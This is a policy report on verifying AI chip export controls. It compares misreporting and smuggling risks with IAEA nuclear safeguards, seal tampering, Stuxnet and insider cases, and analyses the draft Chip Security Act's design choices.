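| Network configuration | Join clusters reported as separate; keep servers off the monitored network | Inspection of the cables, an internet carrier's records |
| Inspectors' access | Choose the date, the route and the staff they meet | Delivery records, building plans, unannounced visits |

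An operator with 2,000 H100s that rents 1,200 of them to a Chinese company could misreport the rental in three ways. It could falsely report that the company uses only 700. It could omit machines, declaring only 1,500 chips and leaving out 500 of those the company uses. Or it could hide the customer, reporting both numbers correctly but naming the tenant as a software firm in Singapore.

The omitted machines are probably the easiest to find, because 500 H100s use about 0.6 megawatts and someone had to import them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The operator could lie in these disclosures too, but its staff cannot edit the records held by customs and the electricity company.

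To find the false report, an inspector would have to compare the logs with what the chips did. The total electricity bill wouldn't help, because the same chips run no matter who rents them.

Hiding the customer takes the least work, because every physical measurement matches the report. An investigator would have to find out who pays the bills, where the users log in from and who receives the finished model. The customer can disguise the logins with a proxy, and a front company can pay from its own bank account. Payments are still worth tracing, because investigators in the Houston case followed wire transfers back to China.

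### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. This working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It considers treaties between states, so it assumes that a whole government may be trying to cheat. It divides verification into checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and checking that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

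| Layer | What it observes | What a cheat would have to corrupt or defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed traces of the chip's own activity | The chip's keys or firmware, or its supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The tap, its installation or the program that analyses the data |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of work, such as power use | The sensors, or the tests that compare their readings with declared jobs |
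| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | The loyalty of everyone who knows |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | The interviewees, who must all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files and informants | The agency's sources, or its ability to recruit them |

The chip itself could provide the most detailed evidence, and some of the necessary security features are already common. But a monitor that relies on the server's CPU has the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. Baker and colleagues expect that governments may have to replace insecure chips. They also list the basic, unsolved software problem of determining what a program does when its owner has deliberately obscured it.

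A network tap avoids some of these difficulties because it is a separate device, and engineers could fit some versions to existing servers. The tap, which could be a FlexHEG network card, records the data chips exchange, and an analysis program checks whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. A tap between servers would miss a job small enough to fit inside one server, but it would record traffic from a large training run, which needs many servers to communicate constantly.

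Analog sensors provide cruder evidence. The operator declares its jobs, and a separate cluster that both sides trust reruns small parts of them to check the declared results. Power meters then show whether the declared jobs account for all the site's work. The operator could cheat by claiming that its jobs ran less efficiently than they did. Suppose a job takes 2,000 chips 60 days at 40% of their peak speed. The operator could declare that it ran at 30% and took 80 days, which is the same amount of useful work. A secret customer could then use the chips for the other 20 days, or 960,000 chip-hours, about a third of what DeepSeek needed for V3. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how efficiently a given job can run and how much power it should use.

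The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready" and envisage private channels for reporting a narrow range of violations. Such programmes work less well if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Interviews have the same limitation. Better lie detectors might help, but the study warns that governments could abuse them. Many of the devices needed for the technical layers don't exist yet, and those layers will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

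The layers also fit the November rule imperfectly. Baker and colleagues designed them to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, while the US threshold is 758 H100s with no minimum time. A cheat using 800 chips inside a site with 50,000 would change the site's power use by less than 2%, which might be within the error of the estimates. The technical layers are meant to identify models, data and code, so they could help to show that someone was training a language model under the recommender exemption. But even a perfect record of the job would not show which company had ordered it. A government would mostly need informants, staff and financial records to find a hidden customer.

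### When one insider controls several checks

If three checks each miss 20% of violations, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If one insider controls all three, they may all miss the same violations, and the share can be as high as 20%. It can't be higher as long as each check still catches 80% by itself.

Most real cases would lie somewhere between. Let $s$ be the share of violations in which one insider blinds all three checks, and assume that the checks fail independently in all other cases. If each check still misses 20% overall, the share that all three miss is

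$$M = s + (1-s)\left(\frac{0.2-s}{1-s}\right)^3.$$

| Violations with an insider who controls all three checks | Violations that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even rare insiders soon account for nearly all missed violations. In the 10% case, a fourth check controlled by the same insider would barely help, however accurate it was, because he would still hide his 10%. A check he couldn't tamper with would cut the total missed from 10.1% to about 5%, even if it missed half of all violations at random. Money for monitoring is therefore often better spent on a mediocre record held by someone else than on another good instrument in the operator's building.

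Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". That seems right for the physical mechanisms but optimistic about the people involved. One site manager might supervise the installation of both the network taps and the power meters. If the same trusted cluster analysed the data from both, anyone who altered its software could defeat two layers at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, and an operator that confined the secret to three loyal people would weaken both. Against a dishonest operator, the six layers might give only as much protection as three or four independent ones.

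Ordinary paperwork can fail in the same way. The Taiwanese server sale passed several reviews and a site visit, but prosecutors say Nvidia's headquarters was relying partly on a manager who was deceiving it.

### What the monitors could leak

A monitor that collects enough data to judge a computing job may also collect enough for someone to steal the model. During training, the traffic between chips can include pieces of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A network tap would therefore be very useful to a spy, or to an inspector who wanted to sell the model. Power readings reveal much less, though a competitor could use them to learn when a large training run had started.

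Baker and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to large-scale computing, vetting the taps and sensors thoroughly, and analysing the data without showing it to the inspectors. Such an analysis might work as follows:

1. The tap keeps only a short fingerprint of each block of traffic, and the operator stores the blocks themselves in encrypted form.
2. The inspector later picks some blocks at random.
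3. The operator loads them into a small trusted cluster, in a room that both sides guard. The cluster checks each block against its fingerprint and reruns that part of the job.
4. The cluster reports only "pass" or "fail", then erases the data.

The operator can't substitute a harmless block afterwards, because its fingerprint would not match. The inspector also doesn't see the model. If the cluster sends out one pass-or-fail answer a day, it releases one bit a day, and leaking all of V3's weights would take about 15 billion years.

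That protection covers only the cluster's official output. A technician who can remove a drive could take everything within hours, so neither side should be able to open the room alone. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the analysis program wrongly passes a forbidden job, the inspector has no data that would reveal the error, so both sides would need to examine the program carefully before using it. Where a monitoring device can also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

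The November rule already creates a more ordinary privacy problem. To sell to a foreign data centre, an exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to pass it to BIS. A chip or server maker could learn a lot about who rents from each of its buyers. Some operators may have promised their customers confidentiality, or local law may prevent them from sharing this information. BIS presumes a forbidden use when the information is missing, so a lawful operator with strict privacy obligations could look the same as a dishonest one.

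An independent auditor could read the customer files and tell the exporter only whether restricted use was below 12 million TPP. This would keep the customers' names private, but a smuggler would need to bribe only the auditor, because nobody at the exporter would see the records. A second auditor could reduce that risk by rechecking a random sample of files. It is unclear whether BIS would accept such a certificate as "sufficient information", but companies can still ask in their comments on the rule.

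## How do nuclear safeguards deal with tampering and insiders, and what carries over to chips?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have worked for decades in plants whose owners may be lying to them. Its methods, called safeguards, take into account that a government can control the building, the staff and the records, as a dishonest operator can in a data centre.

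IAEA safeguards monitor states, while each state is responsible for the physical security that protects its nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs. IAEA inspectors are unarmed and could not stop a burglary. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, urges governments to recognise how much domestic and international safeguards differ, and not to confuse inventory with security. Software that counts GPUs for their owner could easily be mistaken for security in the same way.

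### Declarations and accounts

Most states outside the nuclear powers have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant keeps accounts and periodically takes stock. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary calls any gap between the two "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\mathrm{MUF} = (B + X - Y) - E,$$

where $B$ is the stock at the start, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $E$ is the stock at the end.

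Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left, but the stocktake finds 380 kg. The missing 20 kg would be enough for more than one bomb. It could also be a measurement error, because nobody can weigh plutonium exactly when it is dissolved in acid or stuck inside pipes. If the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the amount received, or 80 kg, inspectors can learn almost nothing from a 20 kg gap.

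Chips are much easier to account for than nuclear material. If the books list 8,000 chips and an inspector finds 7,980, 20 are missing. The owner can still explain the gap by falsely reporting those chips as scrapped. Nuclear plants have the same problem, and the IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for discards and other losses that an operator could invent to balance the books if nobody verified them.

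Nuclear material accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material. The IAEA responded by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A registry of Nvidia's chips would have the same gap, since it would not list the TSMC dies that ended up with Huawei.

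### How much matters, and how soon?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less.

Inspectors also have to find the diversion in time. The glossary estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

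| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says the time available for detection should roughly match these figures, although the IAEA may accept a longer period in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared work. Fresh plutonium therefore needs more frequent checks than reactor fuel.

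Chips have no agreed equivalent. The closest figure in US rules is the threshold of 758 H100s for rented computing, which has no time limit. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which gives a rough idea of what a timeliness goal might look like. At the same efficiency, 1,000 diverted chips would take 117 days to do that much computing, 2,000 would take 58 days and 10,000 would take 12. Monthly inspections could interrupt the 2,000 chips about halfway through, but might come more than two weeks after the 10,000 had finished.

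Diverted chips also need no conversion, so they can start work as soon as someone plugs them in. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure unchanged for decades, but the goal for chips would need regular revision because new chips are faster and developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing.

### Why 299 checks can be enough

Inspectors rarely check everything. If a share $m$ of the items is missing and an inspector picks $n$ at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one missing item is

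$$P = 1-(1-m)^n.$$

If 1% of the items are missing, each pick has a 99% chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that 299 picks all do so is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%, so checking 299 items has a 95% chance of exposing the diversion.

In a smaller stock, each item checked leaves noticeably fewer places for the missing ones to be. The IAEA uses an approximate formula for this,

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

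where $N$ is the size of the stock, $D$ is the number of missing items and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of finding none of them. The inspector rounds the answer up.

| Chips in stock | Missing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 296 |

Above a few thousand chips, the number of checks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the stock. If a smuggler has taken 100 chips out of 100,000, 299 checks have a 26% chance of exposing him, and a 95% chance would take 2,995 checks.

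The IAEA often accepts a detection probability below 95%. Its usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 23, 69 and 230 checks respectively to detect a 1% diversion from a large stock. Even a 20% chance of being caught may deter a government that would face serious consequences. A smuggler who can close one shell company and open another has less to fear, so chip inspectors would probably need a higher chance of detection.

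The inspector must also recognise when material is missing from a selected item, so the IAEA uses different measurements for items missing all or most of their material, part of it, or a small fraction. Someone who read only the stickers on the Super Micro dummies would not have noticed that the real servers were missing. If a smuggler removes four of a server's eight GPUs, the server will still switch on and show the right label, so an inspector has to count the chips inside.

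Travel can cost more than the checks. Suppose 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 200 data centres. Checking a random sample of 299 chips would send inspectors to about 155 of the sites. Inspectors could instead pick 20 sites at random and check every chip there. But if a smuggler had emptied two of the 200 sites, the inspectors would have a 19% chance of visiting at least one of them. Signed challenges over the internet avoid this problem because they can reach every connected chip. Inspectors would then visit only the sites where chips fail to return valid responses.

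### Warnings and bribes

Random sampling works only if the owner cannot predict or influence the selection. If he learns on Friday that inspectors will check one hall on Monday, he can fill its gaps with servers from another hall. Every check will then find a server, so the chance of detection is zero whether the inspectors make 299 checks or 3,000.

The IAEA calls this trick "borrowing". Inspectors can counter it by visiting several plants at the same time or, at plants that make reactor fuel, by inspecting at short notice on a random date. The fuel plant's operator sends declarations to an electronic "mailbox" almost as soon as anything happens, so it has committed to a list before it hears that inspectors are coming.

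A data centre could do the same by filing a nightly list of which chip was in which rack. Signed identities would make it even harder to cover for missing chips with servers borrowed from another hall, because those servers would have the wrong keys. The owner would have to bring the missing chips back from Shenzhen, and almost certainly could not do so in two hours.

Bribery sets a limit that a larger sample cannot overcome. If there is a chance $b$ that the inspector is corrupt and will report nothing, then

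$$P = (1-b)\left[1-(1-m)^n\right].$$

Suppose the chance $b$ that an inspector is corrupt is 20%, and 1% of the chips are missing. The chance that 299 checks lead to a report is then 76%, down from 95% with an honest inspector. Doubling the number of checks raises it only to 80%, and further checks by the same person add almost nothing. If a second inspector, with an independent 20% chance of being corrupt, makes the additional 299 checks instead, the chance rises to 94%. The two inspectors must report separately, because bribing a shared supervisor would silence both.

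### Equipment in someone else's plant

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so the IAEA also leaves seals, cameras and radiation detectors in the plants. Some seals are simple loops of wire with a unique marking. Others use a battery-powered circuit to monitor an optical fibre and record every time the fibre is opened or closed.

The party under inspection controls the building where all this equipment stands. Before the IAEA uses a device, its staff or outside experts look for ways to attack it, and the agency tests that the device works as designed and suits its purpose. Digital devices sign and encrypt their data. They also regularly report their own condition, so that the agency notices a failure or interference early enough to act. If someone has compromised a component essential to a device's security, the agency stops drawing conclusions from that device's data.

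A signature shows that the pictures came from a particular camera, but not that the camera has a clear view. Where rechecking the material would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two measures together. It treats a broken seal or a gap in a recording as a reason to investigate, not as proof of theft, and settles the question by measuring the material. The same rule would suit a chip that stops answering pings.

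Some IAEA systems automatically compare the operator's declarations with sensor records. They can confirm that the two match before the plant takes a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. For chips, the time to require a match is probably before they leave the exporting country, while someone can still stop the shipment.

The IAEA decides for itself whether a device is fit for use, and has special rules for equipment it shares with a state or an operator. BIS has much less control over chip tracking because Nvidia designed both the GPU and Fleet Intelligence. A landmark or power meter that BIS had tested and installed would be closer to an IAEA camera.

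### How easily do seals fail?

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent more than 15 years attacking seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, describes an early study of 94 types of seal, all of which the researchers learned to defeat. An attack counted as a defeat only if it left the original seal or a counterfeit in place, with no sign that anyone had opened it. In one round of the work, the attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to a Los Alamos press release.

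*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) extended the work to 393 attacks on 244 types of seal, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each type by one well-practised person using simple tools.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
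| Cost of repeating it on another seal | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Each extra dollar spent on a seal made the attack only 0.3 seconds longer on average. Johnston notes that seals for nuclear use could also be defeated without high-tech methods.

The evidence behind these numbers is weaker than it looks. The team confirmed only 7% of the attacks in rigorous blind tests, in which real users or inspectors failed to spot the tampering, and another 7% in informal tests. For about half, it persuaded users that the attack worked through a demonstration or a briefing. For the remaining 34%, it relied on its own judgement. The times also leave out practising an attack, which often took much longer than devising it. The work is 20 years old, so it doesn't show how well the IAEA's current seals would do.

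Even so, a median attack cost of $5 is tiny beside a $30,000 chip. Johnston thought 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often meant changing how people installed and inspected the seals than changing the seals themselves. He wanted inspectors to practise on seals that had already been attacked.

Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and erases it as soon as it detects tampering. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until the inspector comes, which gives the attacker time to repair or replace the seal. Erasing the secret leaves the attacker nothing to repair. A tamper-responsive chip that erases its key works on the same principle. Both fail if the attacker can copy the secret before it is erased.

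### When a state removes the cameras

The IAEA's camera monitoring depends on the host country's cooperation, as its experience in Iran shows. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency recordings from some of its monitoring equipment. Later that year it delayed the return of cameras to a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Jerusalem Post quoted Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, complaining that the delay was damaging the agency's ability to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what had happened there.

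In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 others, which ordinary safeguards required, stayed in place. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks it would no longer be able to reconstruct what it had missed. Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium, but they could not find out how many centrifuge parts the workshops had made without cameras.

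The situation became much worse after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to those sites, and that four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling". Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

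Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. It now cannot locate or verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency has not said that Iran diverted any of it, but says it can't rule that out.

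Iran has allowed some inspections since the strikes. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the strikes had not hit. A new war began in February 2026, and JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports only one visit since June 2025, to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That count conflicts with the IAEA's statement, unless it leaves out visits made before the new war.

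Iran argues that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also fears that inspectors will spy on it, especially since the United States offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work. The fear has some basis, because in 1999 American officials told newspapers that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq for spying. Even an honest inspector with a list of a country's AI data centres would face the same suspicion.

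After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could account for chips better than for nuclear material. If tracking stopped for three months, they could count the chips and check their keys to establish where each one was. But they could not find out what the chips had computed in the meantime.

Chip sellers also have more influence over an uncooperative owner than the IAEA has over a state. The agency's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that it did so with Iran in September 2026. Any penalty then depends on the Council's members agreeing, whereas BIS can refuse the next licence by itself. Since 2022, its policy has been to put a foreign company on a warning list if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days, and to move it to the export blacklist after another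 60. That threat is strong while the company wants more American chips, but fairly weak if it has all it needs or can buy Chinese ones.

### Stuxnet and the false readings

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so someone had to carry the malware in, perhaps without knowing it. Parts of Stuxnet were digitally signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as genuine.

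Stuxnet deceived the plant's operators, and this is its most important feature for chip monitoring. The German engineer Ralph Langner found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the gas pressure. Both the staff and the plant's automatic protection system received the false readings. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges, and outside analysts estimated that it destroyed up to 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 machines.

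The IAEA's cameras were separate from the control system. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that they had recorded workers removing broken centrifuges and bringing in new ones. The footage showed that something was badly wrong, though not what had caused it.

A data-centre operator could replay old power or temperature readings to a regulator in the same way. The fresh random number in each challenge already prevents this for a chip's signed replies, and a power meter with its own key could answer fresh challenges too. But even a genuine meter's readings will be misleading if the operator connects it to the wrong cable, so the regulator would still need the electricity company's records.

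Stuxnet also shows why an off-switch needs separate monitoring. If one program both turned chips off and reported whether they were running, a hacker who controlled it could shut down a data centre while the regulator's screen showed every chip running.

### Insiders in the nuclear industry

The most damaging nuclear insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan, stole information. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering company FDO in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco, which enriched uranium for Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1974 Khan spent 16 days at Urenco's Almelo plant translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, later said he had warned his superiors about Khan and been ignored. The Dutch authorities grew suspicious and had Khan moved to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that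 December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers.

Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

Checks on Urenco's uranium could not have exposed Khan, because he took no uranium. Counting chips would likewise not reveal that someone had copied Nvidia's signing key. Khan also worked for a subcontractor, and saw the most sensitive documents because they needed translating. So chip companies would have to consider the contractors who test their firmware or service the machines that load keys, as well as their own engineers.

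Theft of material can be just as hard to notice. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an employee at a research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. He knew how much loss the plant's accounts tolerated and stayed within that limit. Police caught him by chance, when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen some batteries. He had taken only about a twentieth of a significant quantity, so even a safeguards system that met its goals might not have detected the theft. Physical security has to prevent that kind of theft.

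In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan found that insiders had committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known. This is good evidence that guards and fences are not enough, although outsiders may have acted alone in some of the many cases where nobody knows how the material left.

Bunn and Sagan warn managers against relying on background checks, and against assuming that colleagues will report warning signs or that insiders always act alone. The two-person rule, under which nobody may handle sensitive material without a second person present, stops a lone thief but not a pair who share the proceeds, as two Super Micro managers allegedly did in Taiwan.

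Some insiders act to cause damage rather than for profit. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, putting the reactor out of action for more than four months. Investigators suspected an insider but have never publicly identified the culprit. An employee who could issue shut-off orders for AI chips could do comparable damage remotely.

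### Are chips easier to safeguard than uranium?

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Powders, liquids and gases need measuring, with some error; fuel assemblies can be counted | Whole units, which an inspector can count exactly | Chips |
| Built-in identity | None in bulk material, though its composition gives clues to its origin | A serial number and, in newer chips, a secret key | Chips, while the key stays secret |
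| Physical trace of use | Radiation, and tiny particles that can remain for years | Heat and power use while running; no lasting record of the job | Fissile material |
| Ageing | Plutonium-239 loses half its mass in about 24,000 years | Newer models overtake a chip within a few years | Chips |
| Number of sites | Roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards | No complete list; hundreds of chips fit in a rented room | Fissile material |
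| Legal right of inspection | Agreements with more than 180 states | No treaty; depends on contracts, export terms and the host government | Fissile material |
| Quantity that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed figure; perhaps thousands of chips for weeks or months | Chips, for now |

The third row probably shows the most serious disadvantage for chips. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories, which can identify single particles of uranium and measure how enriched they are. These particles may reveal that a plant secretly made weapons-grade uranium, even long afterwards. But a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a film recommendation system. Chip inspectors therefore have to collect evidence of use while the job is running, or depend on records and people.

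A chip register could start at a few factories, long before the chips reach thousands of buyers, an advantage over nuclear goods that the table leaves out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers. The advantage would shrink if China built a full supply chain of its own, because its factories would have no reason to report to an American register.

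In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of six verification layers, concluded that with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. Researchers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would need to set up an inspection system that, though incomplete at first, gave them the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

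That conclusion seems reasonable for a treaty, but it may be too hopeful for export controls. Baker's first task depends on inspectors having access to the hardware, and Iran shows how completely a state can block that access, even when it has a legal duty to grant it. China has not agreed to the American chip controls and has no duty to declare smuggled chips or admit inspectors, so inspectors have to catch the diversion in Malaysia or Thailand, before the chips reach China.

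The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave states a reason to accept inspectors by promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar bargain, in which only countries with certified regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might well accept, because they want chips and have few other places to buy them. China would be much harder to persuade, since current export controls exist largely to keep the best chips from it.

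## Which design choices reduce the risks, and what would the Chip Security Act choose?

Any system of chip checks must specify what a chip reports, who keeps the records and what happens when a check fails. Most of these choices make one attack harder and another easier. The Chip Security Act, which would require US exporters to secure AI chips against diversion, shows how legislators have handled these choices.

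The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Her sources said negotiators had made only "minimal changes", but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text and both houses still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The best guide to its content is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the defence bill.

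### Seven choices

Each row shows what happens if a designer picks the option named first. Picking the alternative reverses the two effects.

| Choice | Attack it makes harder | Attack it makes easier | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, not disable | Shutting down lawful data centres with a stolen signing key | Running a smuggled chip after someone has located it | Report |
| Mandatory, not voluntary | Buying from whichever seller checks least | Using one flaw against every seller, if all adopt the same method | Mandatory for exported chips |
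| Existing chips, not new silicon | Smuggling in the years before new chips arrive | Extracting keys or exploiting old firmware | Existing chips |
| Several authorities, not one | Bribing or hacking one office to clear a diverted chip | Stalling decisions by disabling or pressuring one member | One, the Commerce Department |
| Records held by vendors, not government | Stealing every vendor's records in one break-in | Hiding a diversion with help from the vendor's staff | Either; Commerce may keep its own record |
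| Open design, not secret | Concealing a backdoor or deliberate flaw | Finding a flaw without inside help | Not specified |
| Random inspections, not periodic | Borrowing servers for the day of the visit | Going years without a visit, by luck | "Periodic", which could mean either |

The choice between random and periodic inspections is the easiest because inspectors can do both. Random visits keep owners from filling gaps in their inventory before inspectors arrive, and occasional scheduled visits ensure that no site goes unchecked for years. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman objects that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee random visits. She says she has no legal experience, but her point seems right, since Commerce could satisfy the wording by visiting every site each March.

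Having several authorities matters most when they can switch chips off. If chips only report, a corrupt official can hide a diversion but can't stop anyone's computing, so giving a second agency a copy of the raw results would provide most of the protection. Under the June text, Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments but makes the decisions itself, and it could waive the requirements, partly on the ground that they burden US competitiveness too much. A waiver would be very valuable to smugglers, and a company or foreign government might press officials for one. But Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand, so an official could not grant a waiver secretly.

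Under the June text, Commerce could demand information for its own record of exported chips from anyone who helps design, make, sell, guard or distribute them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, placed the duty only on licence holders and included a drafter's bracketed question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June text still leaves much of the answer to Commerce, which would have to ask the public how companies should share the information securely.

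Vendors could reduce both risks in that row of the table by keeping the chips' replies themselves and sending BIS a short fingerprint of the whole file each night. A thief who broke into BIS would learn nothing about locations from the fingerprints. If a vendor's employee altered last month's replies, the file would no longer match the fingerprint BIS held. The employee could still falsify a reply before that night's fingerprint was made, so BIS would also need some landmarks of its own.

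Open designs are generally safer as long as their security depends only on secrets that can be replaced, such as keys and inspection dates. A smuggler who learns an inspection date gains an advantage for only that visit, but one who discovers a secret flaw in every chip may be able to use it for years. Publishing the design gives honest researchers a chance to find that flaw first. It is less clear whether to publish estimates of what it costs to defeat each check, because they would help smugglers choose the weakest one. The June text requires unclassified reports to Congress but allows a classified annex, where such estimates could sensibly go.

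### How the bill changed

The original bill of May 2025 was stricter and less specific. In a copy published by the House Select Committee on China, a "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, with no list of examples. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, shows many of the changes that followed.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | March and June 2026 texts |
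|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted mechanisms | No list | Audits; certifications by US companies; pings; other reliable ways to locate chips | A similar list; the June text adds attestations by other reliable bodies, and combinations |
| Reports of tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce must require reports (March) or may require them (June) |
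| Later requirements | Study within one year; Commerce must impose suitable measures | Study within two years; Commerce must impose suitable measures | Study within two years; Commerce may impose suitable measures |
| Kill switches | Study of ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips work | No duty to require one | No duty to require one (June) |

The March text quoted by Rehman refers to a final rule "that includes a reporting requirement" for tampering, while the June text has "that may include" one. If negotiators kept the June wording, Commerce could issue a rule that doesn't require a company to tell anyone when it finds its location software disabled. This is probably the most important phrase to check when Congress publishes the final text.

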